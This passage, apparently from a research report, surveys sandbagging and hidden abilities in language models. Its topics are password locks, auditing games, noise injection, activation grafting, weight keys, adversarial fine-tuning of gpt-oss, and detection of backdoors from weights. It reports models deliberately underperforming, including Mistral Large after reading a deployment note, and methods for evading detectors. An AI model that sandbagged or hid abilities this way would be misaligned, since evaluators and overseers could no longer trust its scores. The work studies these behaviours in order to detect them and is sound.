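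Supervised fine-tuning on worked examples quickly recovered the ability from the same models, so the flat learning curve showed only that one kind of training had failed. An evaluator who saw only that curve could easily conclude that the ability was missing. Monitoring the models' reasoning or actions could also detect the behavior.

Jang and colleagues trained their models to resist, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would decide to resist by itself. They did find that current frontier models sometimes reason explicitly about holding back when they have enough information about their training. They judge that the models can reason this way but don't reliably act on it.

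### An auditing game

The UK AI Security Institute and its partners tested elicitation on larger models, with evaluators who didn't know which ones were locked. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the main game, in which a red team prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the other three were benign. A blue team had to identify the sandbagging models and the tests on which they underperformed.

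In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. It caught one of the two sandbaggers, missed the other, and wrongly suspected all three benign models. One of those three was functionally a copy of the small reference model, which the team already knew was harmless, with added layers that did nothing.

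In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and was allowed to fine-tune the models. It trained each model repeatedly on one transcript of a stronger model, Claude Opus, solving a problem from the evaluation. Cedar then scored higher than it had with its password on every test where it had been underperforming. Oak sandbagged only on a set of hacking exercises that required tools, and the team ran out of time to set up training for those. When the researchers did so afterwards, training on one example raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

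Removing Oak's lock with its password raises that score by only 13 points. One example raised it by nearly three times as much, so the gain beyond 13 points must be improvement that the lock never suppressed. The benign models improved too. One gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and the blue team still wrongly called it a sandbagger. At tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100 percent after a single example, because their computer opponent always played the same way and the example contained a winning sequence of moves.

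A jump in score after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a model was sandbagging. But a release decision depends more on what the model can do than on why it scored lower before, so the score after fine-tuning is the better guide. Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers train on the evaluation task to remove any sandbagging.

However, training on one task doesn't always recover abilities on another. Cedar underperformed on a wide range of tests, and training it on an example from almost any of them improved its scores on the others. Training on a science question, for instance, raised its hacking score by 17 points. Training Oak on a set of reasoning puzzles raised its puzzle score by 7 points but didn't raise its hacking score. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests, which had unlocked abilities in earlier studies, improved neither model. An evaluator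 who is worried about biological weapons but trains the model on harmless chemistry is relying on the gains to carry over, as they did for Cedar but not for Oak.

Taylor and colleagues add that both sandbaggers came from the same base model and that only one blue team took part. They also note that password locks may be easier to remove than sandbagging that arises from a model's own goals. Open-ended work such as research may also have no correct demonstrations to train on.

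### Adding noise

Random noise needs no examples of good answers. The idea is that a lock may break more easily than the ability behind it. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added small random numbers to the weights of models with up to about 120 billion weights. They increased the noise in 100 steps, repeated this with five sets of random numbers, and computed the improvement ratio

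φ = m / b,

where b is the model's score without noise and m is its best score at any noise level.

Models that were not sandbagging gained little, with ratios between 1.00 and 1.14. Models prompted to underperform had ratios from 1.18 to 10.3. A password-locked Mistral-7B had a ratio of 3.12 on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction, compared with 1.01 when the prompt contained the password.

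The ratio can be high even when noise recovers no knowledge. A model that follows an instruction to answer wrongly can score well below the 25 percent that guessing earns on four-option questions. If noise only makes the model stop following the instruction and guess, a score of 10 percent would rise to 25 percent, a ratio of 2.5.

In the most convincing case, the model was not told to underperform. Mistral Large was working through some files when it found a note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well at math. It then solved 66.6 percent of 30 grade-school problems. Two noisy copies solved all 30, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the note. Luck is unlikely to explain this. If each answer had an independent two-in-three chance of being right, a copy would get a perfect score about five times in a million, and the chance of even one perfect score among 500 copies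 would be only 0.3 percent.

Later results are much less encouraging. Taylor and colleagues tried a version of the method on Cedar and Oak after the game. The average ratio was 1.09 on tests where the models sandbagged and 1.04 where they didn't, too small a difference to detect sandbagging reliably. On eleven other password-locked models, noise recovered between 0 and 3 percent of the hidden performance. Jang and colleagues, however, did detect their locked models by adding noise. Noise helps only if it disrupts the lock before it damages the ability, and Tice and colleagues expected it to work less well on difficult tasks, where the ability is fragile.

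### Editing the model's activity

*The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 study by Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning as ways to recover hidden abilities. Steering adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs. The study tested models with ordinary password locks and models with a tougher lock that added circuit-breaking, a form of training that disrupts the model's internal activity when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions about weapons of mass destruction, steering failed, but prompting could recover the hidden knowledge from both kinds of model, though less easily from the circuit-broken ones. When the hidden ability was writing code, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken models.

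Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, found that a different kind of steering does work on ordinary locks. They compared a model's activity when it answers honestly with its activity when it sandbags. At each layer, the average difference gives a direction v of length 1. Let h be the layer's activity on a new question and t the honest model's average position along v. The edit is

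h → h − (h · v)v + t v.

The edit replaces the component of h along v with the honest value, t, and leaves the rest of h at that layer unchanged. For example, if h is (3, 4), v is (1, 0) and t is 10, the result is (10, 4).

Making this edit at five well-chosen layers recovered 94 to 101 percent of the hidden performance in eleven password-locked models, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. The test was grade-school science questions. Four of the models show the pattern:

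| Locked model | Honest value written in (%) | Fine-tuning (%) | Value set to zero (%) | Random noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98 | 102 | 34 | 1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96 | 92 | 68 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100 | 100 | 101 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 94 | 100 | 6 | 0 |

The lock worked like a switch with a threshold. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the coordinate was about −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. As the researchers moved it from the locked value to the unlocked one, accuracy stayed low for more than half the distance and then rose steeply. The midpoint of the rise was 61 percent of the way across, near +31, while setting the coordinate to zero covers only 29 percent. A modest shift in the right direction can therefore fail completely, which would explain why the earlier study found that steering didn't work.

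Grafting also worked across subjects. A direction found with school science questions unlocked almost all of the hidden knowledge of hazardous biology. The direction encodes whether the model is holding back, largely regardless of subject. But a direction from a model that sandbags because of its prompt recovered about 0 percent of the knowledge hidden by a fine-tuned lock, so evaluators must find a separate direction for each kind of lock.

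The method's main weakness is that it requires honest answers from the model. Two to five pairs of honest and sandbagged answers are enough, but Le and colleagues used the password to get the honest ones. When they estimated the direction without the password, recovery on hazardous knowledge fell to about 28 percent. An evaluator with no honest answers would be in a similar position.

Grafting failed on a circuit-broken version of Qwen2.5-1.5B. It recovered −11 percent, meaning that it made the model slightly worse, while fine-tuning recovered at most 19 percent. Yet the ability was almost intact, because with the password the model came within four percentage points of the original. Removing the adapter that held the circuit-breaking restored the ordinary lock, which grafting and fine-tuning can both open.

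This is a direct counterexample to the premise that training recovers any hidden ability. But it comes from only one base model and four training runs, and *The Elicitation Game* did recover code-writing from its own circuit-broken models by fine-tuning. The result evidently depends on the model, the task and how hard the evaluator trains. Still, an evaluator who only fine-tuned this model would have seen at most a fifth of the ability, even though the password still brought out almost all of it.

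Le and colleagues also found that a careless test can exaggerate success. On one of the circuit-broken models from *The Elicitation Game*, grafting seemed to recover 89 percent of the hidden performance when they scored only the model's preferred answer letter. When they let the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and only 35 percent counted as real recovery.

Much of this evidence comes from short multiple-choice questions. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) covers 48 locked models with four kinds of lock, but its main tests again use grade-school science questions. The people who built most of these locks also didn't know what the evaluator would try. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) studies the harder case, training models to hide what they know about a vulnerability, with the planned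 elicitation methods known in advance. Those methods include ten rounds of questioning by another model and several kinds of fine-tuning. A developer who wanted to pass a published evaluation would also know its methods in advance.

### Why a password is easier to train away than a key

A password-locked model processes every prompt with the same weights. The components that solve the math problem are in place and connected to each other, and the lock only determines whether the model uses them. The grafting results show how simple such a lock can be, since changing one coordinate at five layers restores the ability. Fine-tuning has to teach the model almost nothing beyond ignoring the lock, and one good example can be enough. A single lock controlling several abilities would also explain why unlocking one can unlock others.

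Until someone applies a weight key, the heads and units it moves sit in the wrong layers and respond to the wrong inputs, so the model doesn't perform the skilled computation. Noise therefore has no switch to disable, and grafting has no skilled behavior to copy, because no prompt makes the public configuration show the hidden ability. For the same reason, the public configuration doesn't possess the ability under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition.

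Jang and colleagues define latent abilities more broadly, also counting an ability as latent if a model with nearby weights has it. A keyed configuration is not very near. If the key moves 5 percent of the weights, and the units it swaps are unrelated and of typical size, each moved weight changes by about √2 times its original size. The total change is then √(2 × 0.05), or about 32 percent, of the size of all the weights together.

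Fine-tuning may still get some help from the hidden training. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers read. A unit that learned to contribute something useful for Spanish still makes the same contribution from the wrong layer, but at the wrong moments. Fine-tuning might learn to reuse such units faster than it could build new ones, but whether it does is an open question.

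El Feghali and colleagues could not extract the invented biographies by fine-tuning, which they describe as a sharp contrast with password locks. The comparison is uneven because the biographies are unrelated facts, while most of the password-locked abilities were skills.

The key still protects facts better than a password does. MMLU is largely a test of separate facts, and training a password-locked model on a few hundred questions restored most of its answers to *other* questions. Those facts were available in the running model, and training only had to get it to use them. If the biographies had been available in the same way, training on half of them should have brought out the rest.

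But the biography test counted only exact answers, so it could miss a skill that came back partially. Hidden training could also let a model learn a skill from less data, even if the skill isn't available at first. An attacker who wants help with virology would benefit from a model that learns the subject from a tenth of the usual data.

### The experiment that is missing

A like-for-like test would fine-tune the public configuration on a little data for a private *skill* and check whether it learns it faster than a model with nothing hidden. Spanish is the obvious choice, because El Feghali and colleagues have already built models that speak it only with the key.

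The experiment needs at least two starting models of the same size, trained on the same English text. One is a tiered model whose keyed configuration has learned Spanish, with the key not applied. The other is an ordinary model that was never tiered. The researcher fine-tunes each on small amounts of Spanish, perhaps 1, 10 and 100 million tokens, and measures how well it predicts unseen Spanish text. If the ordinary model needs 10 million tokens to reach a loss that the tiered model reaches with 2 million, the hidden training has cut the data needed to reach that loss by a factor of five. Excess description length would express the same reduction in bits.

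A few more models would make the answer easier to interpret:

- The same tiered model before its private training. Tiered models learn English slightly more slowly than ordinary ones, and this comparison removes that difference.
- A tiered model whose key unlocks Turkish. Private training makes some units smaller, which might change how fast a model learns anything. If the Turkish model learned Spanish just as quickly, the advantage would have little to do with hidden Spanish.
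- A password-locked model of the same size that shows its Spanish only when the prompt contains the password. If a small amount of data unlocks this model, the training is strong enough to find an ability that is there to be found, and a failure on the tiered model means more.

The experiment would take little compute. El Feghali and colleagues needed about two and a half hours on eight H100 chips to train their 180-million-weight model on 2 billion tokens of Spanish, so a run on 10 million tokens should take about a minute. Outsiders could also run a version of it with McGill-NLP's TLM-70M and its untiered counterpart.

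If the public configuration learned Spanish much faster than the others, fine-tuning would be a partial defense against keys as well as passwords, at least for skills. An evaluator with a realistic budget might then push a model with a hidden skill over a danger threshold that a model without one would not reach. If the public configuration learned no faster, the two models' learning curves would look the same, and an evaluator could not tell whether a key exists by fine-tuning the public configuration.

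Even a clear advantage in learning speed would be hard to use in practice. The experiment works because the researcher can compare the locked model with a twin that has nothing hidden in it. An evaluator of a new frontier model has no such twin, so if the model learns virology quickly, she can't tell whether the ability was already there, hidden behind a key, or the model is simply good at biology.

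## Evaluations that modify the weights, and the bound they support

An evaluator who can't tell why a model learns virology quickly can still measure how good at virology it becomes. She plays the attacker, spends a fixed budget on modifying the weights, and tests the result. If the modified model stays well below the danger threshold, she would like to conclude that a real attacker with the same budget would also fail to reach it.

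### What the bound says

Let K be a class of transformations, such as all the ways of fine-tuning a model. Let c(T) be the cost of a transformation T, and s(T(θ)) the score of the model it produces. A *budgeted bound* with budget B and threshold τ is the claim that

s(T(θ)) < τ for every T in K with c(T) ≤ B.

Without a budget, the claim would be false for almost any model, because enough training can replace everything the weights contain. A larger budget or a wider class makes the claim stronger and harder to support.

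Evaluators can state the bound in dollars, training steps, examples or skilled labor, and the choice of unit affects how reassuring it sounds. Casper and colleagues point out that a model might resist thousands of steps of fine-tuning, yet those steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Let S* be the highest score achievable within the budget. The evaluator doesn't observe S* directly. She tries some transformations, and the best of them scores Ŝ, so she knows only that S* is at least Ŝ. To get an upper bound, she also has to assume that her search was nearly as good as any search within the budget. If the threshold is 60 and her best version scored 45, she can conclude that S* is below 60 only if no method within the budget would have gained another 15 points.

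Tse and colleagues write that simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds" than ordinary testing, but that is true only with this extra assumption. Without it, a failed attempt to modify a model may be better evidence than a failed prompt, but it still shows only what one team couldn't do.

### How far a weaker search can fall short

Che and colleagues tried to remove a Llama model's knowledge of hazardous biology, and their results show how large the shortfall can be. For each of their eight removal ("unlearning") methods, the table compares the best of five prompt attacks with the best of six attacks on the weights or internal activity. Guessing scores about 25 percent. The last column gives a rating of the model's ordinary conversation before any attack.

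| Unlearning method | No attack (%) | Best prompt attack (%) | Best attack on weights or activity (%) | Conversation (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 |
| Random misdirection (RMU) | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 7.1 |
| Representation noising | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
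| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31 | 32 | 64 | 7.8 |

The fine-tuning took very little compute and data. No run used more than 16 training steps or 128 examples, and the adversarial runs trained on biology papers, not on test questions. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points. Only tamper attack resistance withstood most of the fine-tuning attacks, with just one of nine raising the score by more than 10 points, but that model could barely hold a conversation.

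Fine-tuning also gave a fairly cautious estimate of what new prompts could achieve. The team compared attacks on 65 models, mostly snapshots from different stages of unlearning. The better of two kinds of adversarial fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of them. The UK AI Security Institute supplied another prompt attack that most of the team had no access to, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. A company that never publishes its weights could therefore fine-tune its own model to estimate what a future jailbreak might extract.

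This regularity is useful but has exceptions. All 65 models descend from one Llama model, so they are far from 65 independent trials. On the original model, which is not among the 65, a prompt reached 75 percent, while no attack on the weights or activity exceeded 71 percent. An evaluator therefore needs both prompts and attacks on the weights or activity, and even then she learns only how her attacks compare with each other.

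### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, a decision it based partly on this kind of search. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar computing budget, who could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The researchers then used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to make the larger gpt-oss model, with 120 billion weights, as capable as they could in biology and hacking.

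The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing requests. For biology, they then rewarded it for solving specialist problems with a web browser. They gave it extra practice at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, because early tests showed it was furthest behind human experts at this task.

The released model scored zero on a biology test of long written questions about creating biological threats. It refused to answer them, so the score was a poor measure of its ability. After the training, it scored above the expert baseline of roughly 20 percent, though it still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in procedures.

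The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" danger level. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points more than the open model DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

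Training on 264 puzzles from security competitions hardly improved the model's hacking, and its gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error. Supervised fine-tuning and other ways of choosing among attempts never added more than four points. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it got hints, so that test could not be used to compare them. Many failures, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach, had little to do with hacking.

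Attackers are also limited by how many attempts they can make. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75 percent of the professional puzzles if it had 367 tries at each. Someone searching public code for flaws on their own computer could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on another company's network probably couldn't.

The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little biological capability to what open models already offered, but wouldn't significantly advance the frontier, and OpenAI released it. The argument is that o3 is below "High" and the modified gpt-oss is at most about as capable as o3, so gpt-oss is below "High" even in an attacker's hands. This holds only if the tests rank models by how dangerous they are and no other training an attacker could afford would make gpt-oss much more capable than the modified version.

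Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why other training might have made the model more capable. Their datasets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not put back the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out before pretraining. They also ran tests on a near-final version of the model, which they expected to be similar to the released version.

The evaluation group METR reviewed the method before the release. METR (2025) noted that o3 had already passed the expert baseline on three of the four biology evaluations, so a lot depended on the fourth, ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in procedures. METR made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI counted nine as adopted and METR counted eight.

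METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI did not share the internal thresholds it said it had set in advance for biology and chemistry, or explain its reasons for them. Outsiders could therefore see the score that the search reached but not the score that would have stopped the release. METR also points out a case outside its review, in which a biology company with more resources heavily retrains the model for legitimate work and publishes the result. An attacker could then start from the company's version and save most of the cost.

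### Model size and the cost of searching

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured how the danger from a model with its safeguards removed changes with its size. They tested Llama and Qwen models with half a billion to 405 billion weights. They calculated danger by multiplying a model's accuracy on questions related to weapons of mass destruction by the share of dangerous requests it complies with.

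In the Llama family, accuracy in biology rose from about 55 percent for the smallest model to about 85 percent for the largest. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5 percent of dangerous requests, but after the researchers removed the safeguards, compliance reached up to 95 percent. At 5 percent compliance, the measure would be 0.03 for the smallest model and 0.04 for the largest, compared with 0.52 and 0.81 at 95 percent. Tests of the original models therefore make large and small ones look about equally safe, even though the larger ones are more dangerous once the safeguards are removed.

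The measure is crude because a model that knows no biology would still score about 0.24 if it guessed every answer and complied with 95 percent of requests. Dombrowski and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured accuracy on harmless questions, so their figures may be too high if models are worse at answering dangerous ones.

Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy. The public models already had the knowledge, and the researchers could read it from the probabilities those models gave to each answer letter. The widening gap thus reflects willingness to answer, and doesn't show that larger models have more abilities hidden from such a test.

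Two findings bear on the assumption that an evaluator's search was near the best possible. Fine-tuning cut the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 points, a loss that was not visible in the multiple-choice scores. An evaluator can evidently damage the model while trying to bring out its best performance. Subtracting a single "refusal direction" from the weights removed refusals with little loss of quality, so trying more than one method is worthwhile.

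Searching also gets harder as models grow. With eight H100 chips, the researchers could fine-tune the 405-billion-weight Llama only in a compressed form and couldn't apply the subtraction method to it, so their search was least thorough for the model that tampering could affect most.

### What developers did and what frameworks ask for in late 2026

Published tests of modified versions are still uncommon. Casper and colleagues reviewed the reports for ten of the most downloaded open language models of 2025, and only the one for gpt-oss described such tests, though other developers may have run tests without reporting them. Thinking Machines also reported tests of modified versions of Inkling in July 2026, but only of versions trained to comply with harmful requests. OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss to get better at biology and hacking.

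Other developers try to keep a dangerous ability out of the weights. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot said in October it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it did so by cutting hacking data. The important figure for a budgeted bound is the cost of training the lost ability back in.

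The evidence on that is mixed. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted adversarial fine-tuning much better than models that developers had patched after training. But OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found that it did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that reduction.

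In their November 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues ask for more than most developers have reported. They consider adversarial fine-tuning tests necessary before an open release and want auditors to have full access to the weights. They sort models into green, yellow and red zones. A model belongs in the green zone, and qualifies for full release, only if the remaining risk is acceptable for both the original and modified versions. They also say developers should repeat the affected tests whenever the training data, the tools or the type of release changes materially.

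For models in the yellow zone, the framework suggests a gradual release. Its example is GLM-5.3. Z.AI, one of the two organizations behind the framework, first gave the model to vetted security partners, then offered it through its own service, and finally published it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety. Such stages give evaluators time to search before the release becomes irreversible.

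These frameworks are voluntary, as are many of developers' promises about elicitation. Amazon reported under the Hiroshima process, an international scheme for voluntary disclosure, that it checks its Nova models against danger thresholds with "maximal capability assessments" (Amazon's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* entry). The phrase could cover anything from careful prompting to months of adversarial training.

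The European Union has gone further with its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. According to Tse and colleagues, the code requires providers of open models with systemic risk to evaluate the models and test them adversarially. Someone who modifies a model becomes its provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A person who applied a key and distributed the result might well qualify as its provider, but only after the original developer had published the weights.

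A duty to test adversarially doesn't specify how much a developer must spend. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) argues that regulators should weigh what an evaluation reveals against its burden, and asks researchers to document both. In effect, proportionality sets B. If two methods find equally strong versions of a model, the cheaper one is enough, but a regulator can judge that only if someone has also run the more expensive one.

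### Testing the forms that people will run

Many users run a modified model without thinking of it as modified, such as a compressed copy that fits on their computer or a version fine-tuned for their language or profession. Casper and colleagues list pruning (deleting less important weights), merging several models, and quantization (storing weights with fewer bits) among the changes that can impair a model's safety. Tse and colleagues add that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can erode a model's safety training even when nobody intends it.

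Compression can also bring back knowledge that a developer tried to remove. Che and colleagues cite earlier work in which quantization undermined unlearning. A plausible reason is that unlearning may change the weights so little that quantization's coarse rounding can erase the change while leaving the older knowledge in place.

Developers increasingly publish compressed weights. Amazon (2026) released Ergo, an open-weight model for software work, on December 1, and Amazon's page for the files lists 8-bit and 4-bit number formats. If a developer tests a 16-bit version and publishes a 4-bit one, the scores are for different weights from the ones it published. Testing the published files and the most popular conversions takes little computing, because ordinary compression requires far less than fine-tuning. Evaluators can't test every fine-tuned version that people will make, but they can include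 a few typical ones.

### A budget for someone who has the key

Tse and colleagues sort attackers into four groups by their resources, from ordinary users who run published tools to actors with the money and expertise of a developer. Someone with a key doesn't fit this scale, because she needs no training data and no more skill than an ordinary user, and applying the key took about a millisecond in the smaller tiered model of El Feghali and colleagues.

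The difficulty comes from the word "cost" in the definition of the bound. If c(T) is the cost of *carrying out* a transformation, then every key is within even the smallest budget, and K would contain around 2^48,000 keys for that model. The evaluator could try only a tiny share of them, so assuming that her search was near the best possible would amount to assuming that no key exists.

Alternatively, c(T) could include the resources needed to find the transformation. Finding a well-made key would then far exceed any budget, and the bound can be true and useful. But it would apply only to people who don't already have the key.

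More money helps very little. Suppose a chip costs two dollars an hour and can test one key per second. A million dollars then buys 1.8 billion tests, enough to try every 30-bit seed if the evaluator knows the program that turns seeds into keys. A billion dollars would be enough to try every 40-bit seed, but a seed can easily have 256 bits.

Fine-tuning might reach the hidden ability without the key, as it does in most password-locked models, but nobody has shown this for a skill behind a weight key. A bound on what the public can do would also stop holding if someone posted a six-kilobyte key online, because everyone with the model's files could then use it.

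### What a tester may honestly claim

Suppose a team has spent a million dollars trying to make a model dangerous. The threshold is 60, and its best version scored 45. It could write:

> Nobody starting from these files and public knowledge will raise the model's score on this test to 60 by spending up to $1 million on the listed methods of fine-tuning, pruning, merging or editing. Our best version scored 45. We assume that no other use of those methods within the budget would have scored 15 points higher.

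Each part of this claim needs support:

- **The files.** The team tested the exact weights that the developer will publish, in each number format it will offer.
- **The search.** The team has used the same methods on models with a known hidden ability, without being told how to unlock it, and reports how much it recovered. A team that recovers a fifth of the ability in such models has little reason to assume that only 15 points are missing.
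- **The test.** The final score comes from problems that played no part in training the model or choosing the best version. OpenAI did this for hacking, using one set of puzzles to decide when to stop training and another for the final result. The team also has to explain why a score below 60 means that the model would not help much with the real threat.
- **The date.** Computing gets cheaper and methods improve, while the published files stay available. What costs a million dollars today may cost a tenth of that in a few years, so the claim needs a date and a margin for later progress.
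- **The absence of a secret.** Nobody has information about the weights, such as a key, that would make a dangerous change much easier to find. The team's million dollars of experiments can't establish this. The evidence has to come from the weights themselves or from the record of how the developer trained them.

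## Auditing the weights and the training record

An auditor who suspects a hidden key can start with a weight-level audit, which examines the weights for concealed abilities instead of judging the model by its outputs.

### Searching for a key

The most direct audit of this kind is to search for the key, a permutation of the weights. Guo and colleagues state this task as a yes-or-no problem called EXISTS-PERM. Given a network, test questions with their correct answers, and a threshold L, an inspector must decide whether any permutation of the weights brings the network's average error on those questions below L.

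They proved that this problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. This problem is in NP because the inspector only has to apply a proposed permutation and run the test. It is NP-complete because a fast method for solving every case of it would also give a fast method for every other problem in NP.

The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. For example, one puzzle has four statements, a, b, c and d, and two rules. Exactly one of a, b and c must be true, and exactly one of b, c and "not d" must be true. The matching network has four weights, two equal to 1, which stands for "true", and two equal to −1, which stands for "false". It multiplies each of four inputs by its weight and adds the results.

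Each rule becomes a test question. The inputs are (1, 1, 1, 0) for the first rule and (0, 1, 1, −1) for the second, and the correct answer to both is −1. Three terms that are each 1 or −1 add up to −1 only if exactly one of them is 1, so the network answers correctly only if its weights satisfy the rule. With the weights in the order 1, 1, −1, −1, it gets both questions wrong. In the order −1, 1, −1, 1, it gets both right, so the puzzle has a solution in which b and d are true. A fast method for EXISTS-PERM would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind by trying each possible number of true statements. Mathematicians already knew that these puzzles are NP-complete.

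The NP-completeness proof by Guo and colleagues does not support their conclusion that detecting a hidden network is computationally infeasible in general. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, such as networks built out of logic puzzles, and many typical cases of NP-complete problems are easy. Cryptographers require a cipher to be hard to break when its key is chosen at random, and nobody has proved that detection is hard in this sense for TrojanNets or tiered models.

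Even for the hardest cases, infeasibility is a conjecture, because nobody has proved that P differs from NP, meaning that some problems in NP have no fast general method. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the widely held belief that solving 3-SAT, a close relative of the puzzle above, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. The paper gives a method whose running time grows more slowly, and OpenAI released its own refutation. Many proofs that other problems are hard relied on the old belief and have lost that support, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

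EXISTS-PERM is still NP-complete, and the new algorithm gives an inspector no practical help. A running time of 2^(n/log₂ n), for example, is sub-exponential, but with a million variables it comes to about 2^50,000 steps.

A generous threshold L can make the search easy, but it also lets innocent networks pass, as the matching experiment showed. The inspector can avoid these false alarms by accepting only permutations that a short key generates, but then she must go back to trying keys one at a time unless she finds a shortcut.

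One possible shortcut is to start from a random arrangement and keep any swap that raises the score. Guo and colleagues mention this general kind of random search but suspect there are too many permutations for it to work. The search also works only if partly correct keys score better than wrong ones, and in the biography model of El Feghali and colleagues they scored barely better.

The inspector also has to suspect the right ability. Guo and colleagues assume she knows the secret task and has labelled examples of it. A search that scores each arrangement on virology would miss a key that unlocks hacking.

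### Traces in the weights

An auditor can also look for marks that keyed training leaves, such as the unusually small units in the tiered models. Suppose a detector flags 90 percent of tiered models and 5 percent of ordinary ones, and one model in 10,000 has a key. A flag multiplies the odds of a key by 18, but the chance is still only about 1 in 560, so the auditor would have good reason to question the developer but little reason to accuse it.

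A clean result from the same detector cuts the odds that a key was planted by a factor of about nine and a half, but only if whoever planted it did not try to avoid detection. El Feghali and colleagues regard the small units as a weakness in their access control and list reducing them as future work, so later tiered models may not show this trace.

Research on backdoors gives some idea of how well such detectors work. A backdoor is a hidden behavior set off by a particular trigger in the input. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a program called TrojAI to detect backdoors in finished models. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that analyzing the weights is fast and works best on small models when the inspector has reference models to compare, but works much less well on large, complex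 models.

The most successful approach in TrojAI, especially for larger models, worked backward from a model's behavior to the trigger. This approach has no direct counterpart for keys, because no input can apply a key. The program also found "natural" Trojans. These are weaknesses that arise by accident in ordinary training, but an attacker can exploit them like planted ones. An unusual pattern in the weights may likewise have an innocent cause.

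In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) distinguished poisoned adapters from benign ones with 100 percent accuracy for three small language models, with 2 to 3 billion weights each. Their detector reduces each adapter to 20 numbers, five statistics for each of four attention matrices, and was trained on labelled examples of both kinds of adapter.

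The need for labelled examples is hard to meet. Khilar (2026) reports in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that the adapter study used 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters for each model. McGill-NLP's collection has only eight tiered models. Khilar also cites another study in which a detector scored a perfect 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights but only 0.65 on models with 7 billion, where guessing would score 0.5.

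Khilar's own method subtracts the weights of a trusted base model from those of the fine-tuned suspect model. For each token in the vocabulary, it measures how strongly the difference acts on that token, then compares the result with the same measurement on a few clean fine-tuned versions of the base model. The method needs no poisoned examples and never runs the suspect model.

The comparison is essential because fine-tuned versions of a model tend to amplify the same tokens. The rankings of all tokens in two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. In one test, a model had learned to agree with users' wrong suggestions whenever a prompt began with "Quartz ledger:", and the method picked out "ledger" from 49,152 tokens.

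The method found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted, in two models with a few hundred million weights. But an attacker who knew the method and trained the model to suppress the signal defeated it completely without weakening the backdoor. The backdoor also remained 97 percent effective after all the weights that the method reads were restored to their original values. So the signal accompanies the backdoor but isn't what makes it work.

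The method also requires a base model that the auditor trusts. A tiered model has its key from the start of pretraining, so there is no clean earlier version to subtract. The method would suit a case in which someone downloads an ordinary model, retrains it to add a key and redistributes it, because an auditor could subtract the original and study what changed.

### Proofs that some backdoors leave no detectable trace

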